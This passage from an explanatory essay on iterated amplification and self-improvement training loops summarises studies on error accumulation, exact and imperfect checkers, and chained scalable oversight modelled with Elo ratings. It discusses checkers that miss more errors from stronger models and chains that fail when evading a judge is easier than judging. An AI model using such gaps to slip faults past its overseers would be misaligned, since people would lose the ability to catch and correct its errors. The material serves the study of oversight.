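In the permutation task, each level of difficulty acts like a round. An answer about powers 4 to 7 needs two correct replies about powers 2 and 3, so a is about 2 if errors are independent. If learning added 0.1% error at each of the five levels, the error at the top level would be about 3.1%. The measured loss per level was slight. Training kept returning to easier questions, so the model could keep reducing its errors on them while it learned the harder ones.

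In the distance task, the overseer could also remove some of the model's old errors by looking up facts, even without an outside score. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y, the overseer got one suggestion from the model, then either got a second from the model or picked a random neighbour of x. It looked up whether each suggestion was next to x and rejected any that was not. If both passed, it asked the model how far each was from y and chose the closer one. When replies were inconsistent, it could answer "?" instead of guessing.

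The experiments provide little evidence about human error because the overseer was a program with correct rules. A small mistake in those rules would have ruined the result. If the overseer had left out the extra application of σ for odd powers, it would have computed σ³ as σ². It would then have computed σ⁶ by applying the wrong σ³ twice, which gives σ⁴. Half of the powers at the first level would be wrong, three quarters at the second and 31 of 32 at the fifth. Training would still have gone smoothly, because the model's answers would have matched the overseer's more and more closely.

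### Gains that slow down with an exact checker

An exact checker keeps wrong answers out of the training data, so experimenters can see what repetition does without that source of error. Strozzi (2026) tested this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, using a Qwen model with four billion parameters. The model saw two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a date or a name, and had to write a short program that made the same change. The checker ran the programs on examples the model had not seen, and only those that passed went into the training data for the next version. The experiment had two rounds of retraining and used no larger model or human judge.

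Strozzi uses "amplify" more narrowly than Christiano. In this sense, a loop amplifies if it makes solutions more common that the original model could already find with enough attempts. It compounds if the gains accelerate from round to round, or if the trained model goes beyond what the original could reach. The percentages of tasks with at least one correct program were as follows:

| Tasks | Original model, 8 attempts | Trained model, 8 attempts | Original model, 64 attempts | Trained model, 64 attempts |
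|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 38.0 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the original with eight attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the original model did better at 64 attempts every time. Training had made the model's usual solutions more likely and its rare ones less likely.

The gains also slowed. Averaged over the four runs, the first round added 7.2 points on the easier tasks and the second added 1.9. On the harder tasks the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The two-number model predicts this pattern when a is below 1, because each gain is then a times the one before. Two rounds are too few to estimate a. The training data contained no wrong answers, so something else slowed the gains, and a loop can stop improving even if no errors accumulate.

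Strozzi suggests that the exact checker may explain the result, because it rewards only what the model already produces. Other kinds of training may do better. Strozzi cites work by Liu and colleagues in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks solved problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, obtained much larger gains with a similar loop, which imitates what happens when users publish the AI outputs that worked and developers train the next model on them. Another four-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A validator discarded plans that failed. Each new generation trained on the shortest valid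 plan that any earlier generation had found for each task.

After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for blocks, 401% for rovers and 196% for Sokoban, with most of the improvement in the first three generations. With filtering, the model went from solving 52 block tasks to 154. Without it, the number peaked at 84 and then fell to 79, even though the fifth generation had trained on 4,017 examples, compared with 356 with filtering.

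These results are compatible with Strozzi's because the two studies measure different things. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the original model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. It solves about 4 tasks with one attempt at each and about 77 with 64 attempts at each. After training, it has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 tasks and never solves the other 50. It now solves about 20 tasks with one attempt at each, five times as many as before, but only 50 with 64 attempts at each.

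Corrêa and colleagues counted successes in single attempts and did not test how many tasks the original model could solve with 64 attempts at each. Their 356 training examples each came from a different block task, so the original model and the first four generations had together solved 356 of these tasks at least once, more than twice as many as the fifth generation solved in one pass. Much of the fifth generation's improvement could therefore come from regularly solving tasks that earlier models solved only occasionally.

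Later generations also found longer plans. In the block tasks, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. Corrêa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to go beyond its training examples. They may be right, but the original model might also have found such plans on rare occasions.

Amplification can gain new ability in a way that neither loop can, because the overseer supplies a way to divide questions. The 2018 model began with random answers and learned to compute 63rd powers by combining smaller powers. If people can't divide a problem usefully, amplification loses this advantage, and its gains may level off like those in Strozzi's experiment.

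### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Even an exact check of the final answer can let mistakes into the next round. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) points out that a solution may contain several errors that cancel out. Because the final answer is right, the solution passes the check, and the next model trains on the faulty reasoning.

When the checker has mistaken beliefs, the model tends to adopt them. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that retrains on its own output after a checker removes whatever looks implausible. They proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the estimates converge on the checker's best guess. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimates converge but not their final values.

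Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and the checker believes it is 103. A model that starts at 110 will improve until it reaches 103, but a model that starts at 101 will get worse until it reaches the same value. If each round halves the distance to the checker's belief, then a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, and the error settles at 3, which is the checker's own error, wherever the model started.

A checker that knows more than the model can still help a great deal. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits became clearer and more realistic with a checker but degraded severely without one.

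Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, separate the errors that a checker catches from those it misses. In the loop they study, a small model answers questions and a checker model accepts or rejects each answer. A teacher model replaces the rejected answers, and the small model trains on the replacements. The loop reduces errors that the checker catches, so their *a* is below 1. It does not directly correct errors that the checker accepts, so their *a* stays near 1 unless the model happens to improve on them anyway. In a simulation, the error rate of the answers that users received fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off. The checker's estimate of this rate was 4.6%.

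Rajput and colleagues could not reproduce this levelling off with real language models, because the training made the small models worse. They did confirm that the checker's estimate can fail to track the true error rate. In one run on school mathematics, the true error rate of the delivered answers moved between 14% and 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. Although this was only one run, the gap is too large to be noise.

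They also measured how often the checker missed wrong answers from different models. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Stronger models made more convincing mistakes. This is a problem for amplification, in which the human stays the same while the model improves. But the human's assistants improve too, and stronger checkers missed far fewer wrong answers. On harder mathematics problems, replacing a checker with either of two stronger ones cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. One of the stronger checkers rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so some of its improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones.

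Whether hidden errors grow may therefore depend on whether the overseer improves as fast as the model. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) improved the checker too, by training it to imitate a version of itself that had more information. They then used its feedback to train the main model, whose success rate on first attempts rose 30% above the level at which standard reinforcement learning had stopped improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether training a checker this way escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

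Repeated training can also do damage unrelated to the checker. The same survey describes experiments by Lin in which a coding model's success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the rewards were correct. So in the two-number model, training itself can make b large.

Long loops also give ordinary software bugs time to do harm. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system for detecting faked medical images, which typically improved for 4 to 10 rounds and then got worse. In one batch of runs, a five-character bug made the acceptance test pass every proposed change. The main evaluation used different code and did not reveal the bug.

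None of these experiments kept a human overseer through several rounds, so nobody knows what a and b would be with one. Measuring them would require independently checking a sample of answers in every round, because the overseer's own verdicts miss the errors that matter most.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

Developers can choose how far each round should go. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a chain in which a trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so the probabilities multiply:

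P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A failure at any link is permanent in this model, and later links can't repair it.

Adding links narrows the gap in ability that each overseer has to bridge, which raises each probability. But it also adds more probabilities to multiply. Engels and colleagues express the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer is d points behind at a given link, the probability that it succeeds is

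p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

At 400 points behind, the overseer succeeds one time in eleven. At 400 points ahead, it succeeds ten times in eleven.

Suppose that the final system is 1,200 points above the first overseer, but that overseeing is enough easier than evading oversight to give every overseer an 800-point advantage. With n equal links, each overseer is 1,200/n − 800 points behind, or ahead if the result is negative. A chain of one link succeeds 9% of the time, three links 75% and six links 83%. Beyond about seven links, the chain becomes less reliable, and with a hundred links it succeeds only 34% of the time, because the small risks at each link add up.

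Without a head start, adding links lowers the chance of success. For a total gap of 400 points, one link succeeds 9% of the time, two links 6% and four links 2%. Each overseer is more likely to fail than to succeed, however small the step. Small steps therefore help only if judging a slightly stronger system is easier than fooling the judge.

For debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of success at a gap of 400 points, even with the best number of links in the chain, compared with 50% for a judge who chose at random. They calculated this figure from tests of single links and did not run an actual chain.

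The calculation also assumes that links fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may not. Dependence can make a chain more or less reliable. If links failed only because of one rare flaw that broke them all at once, a chain of ten links, each 99% reliable, would fail 1% of the time instead of about 10%. But in a chain of safety assessments, each approved system helps assess the next. If an early overseer approves a system with a subtle fault, that system may be worse at noticing the same fault in its successor.
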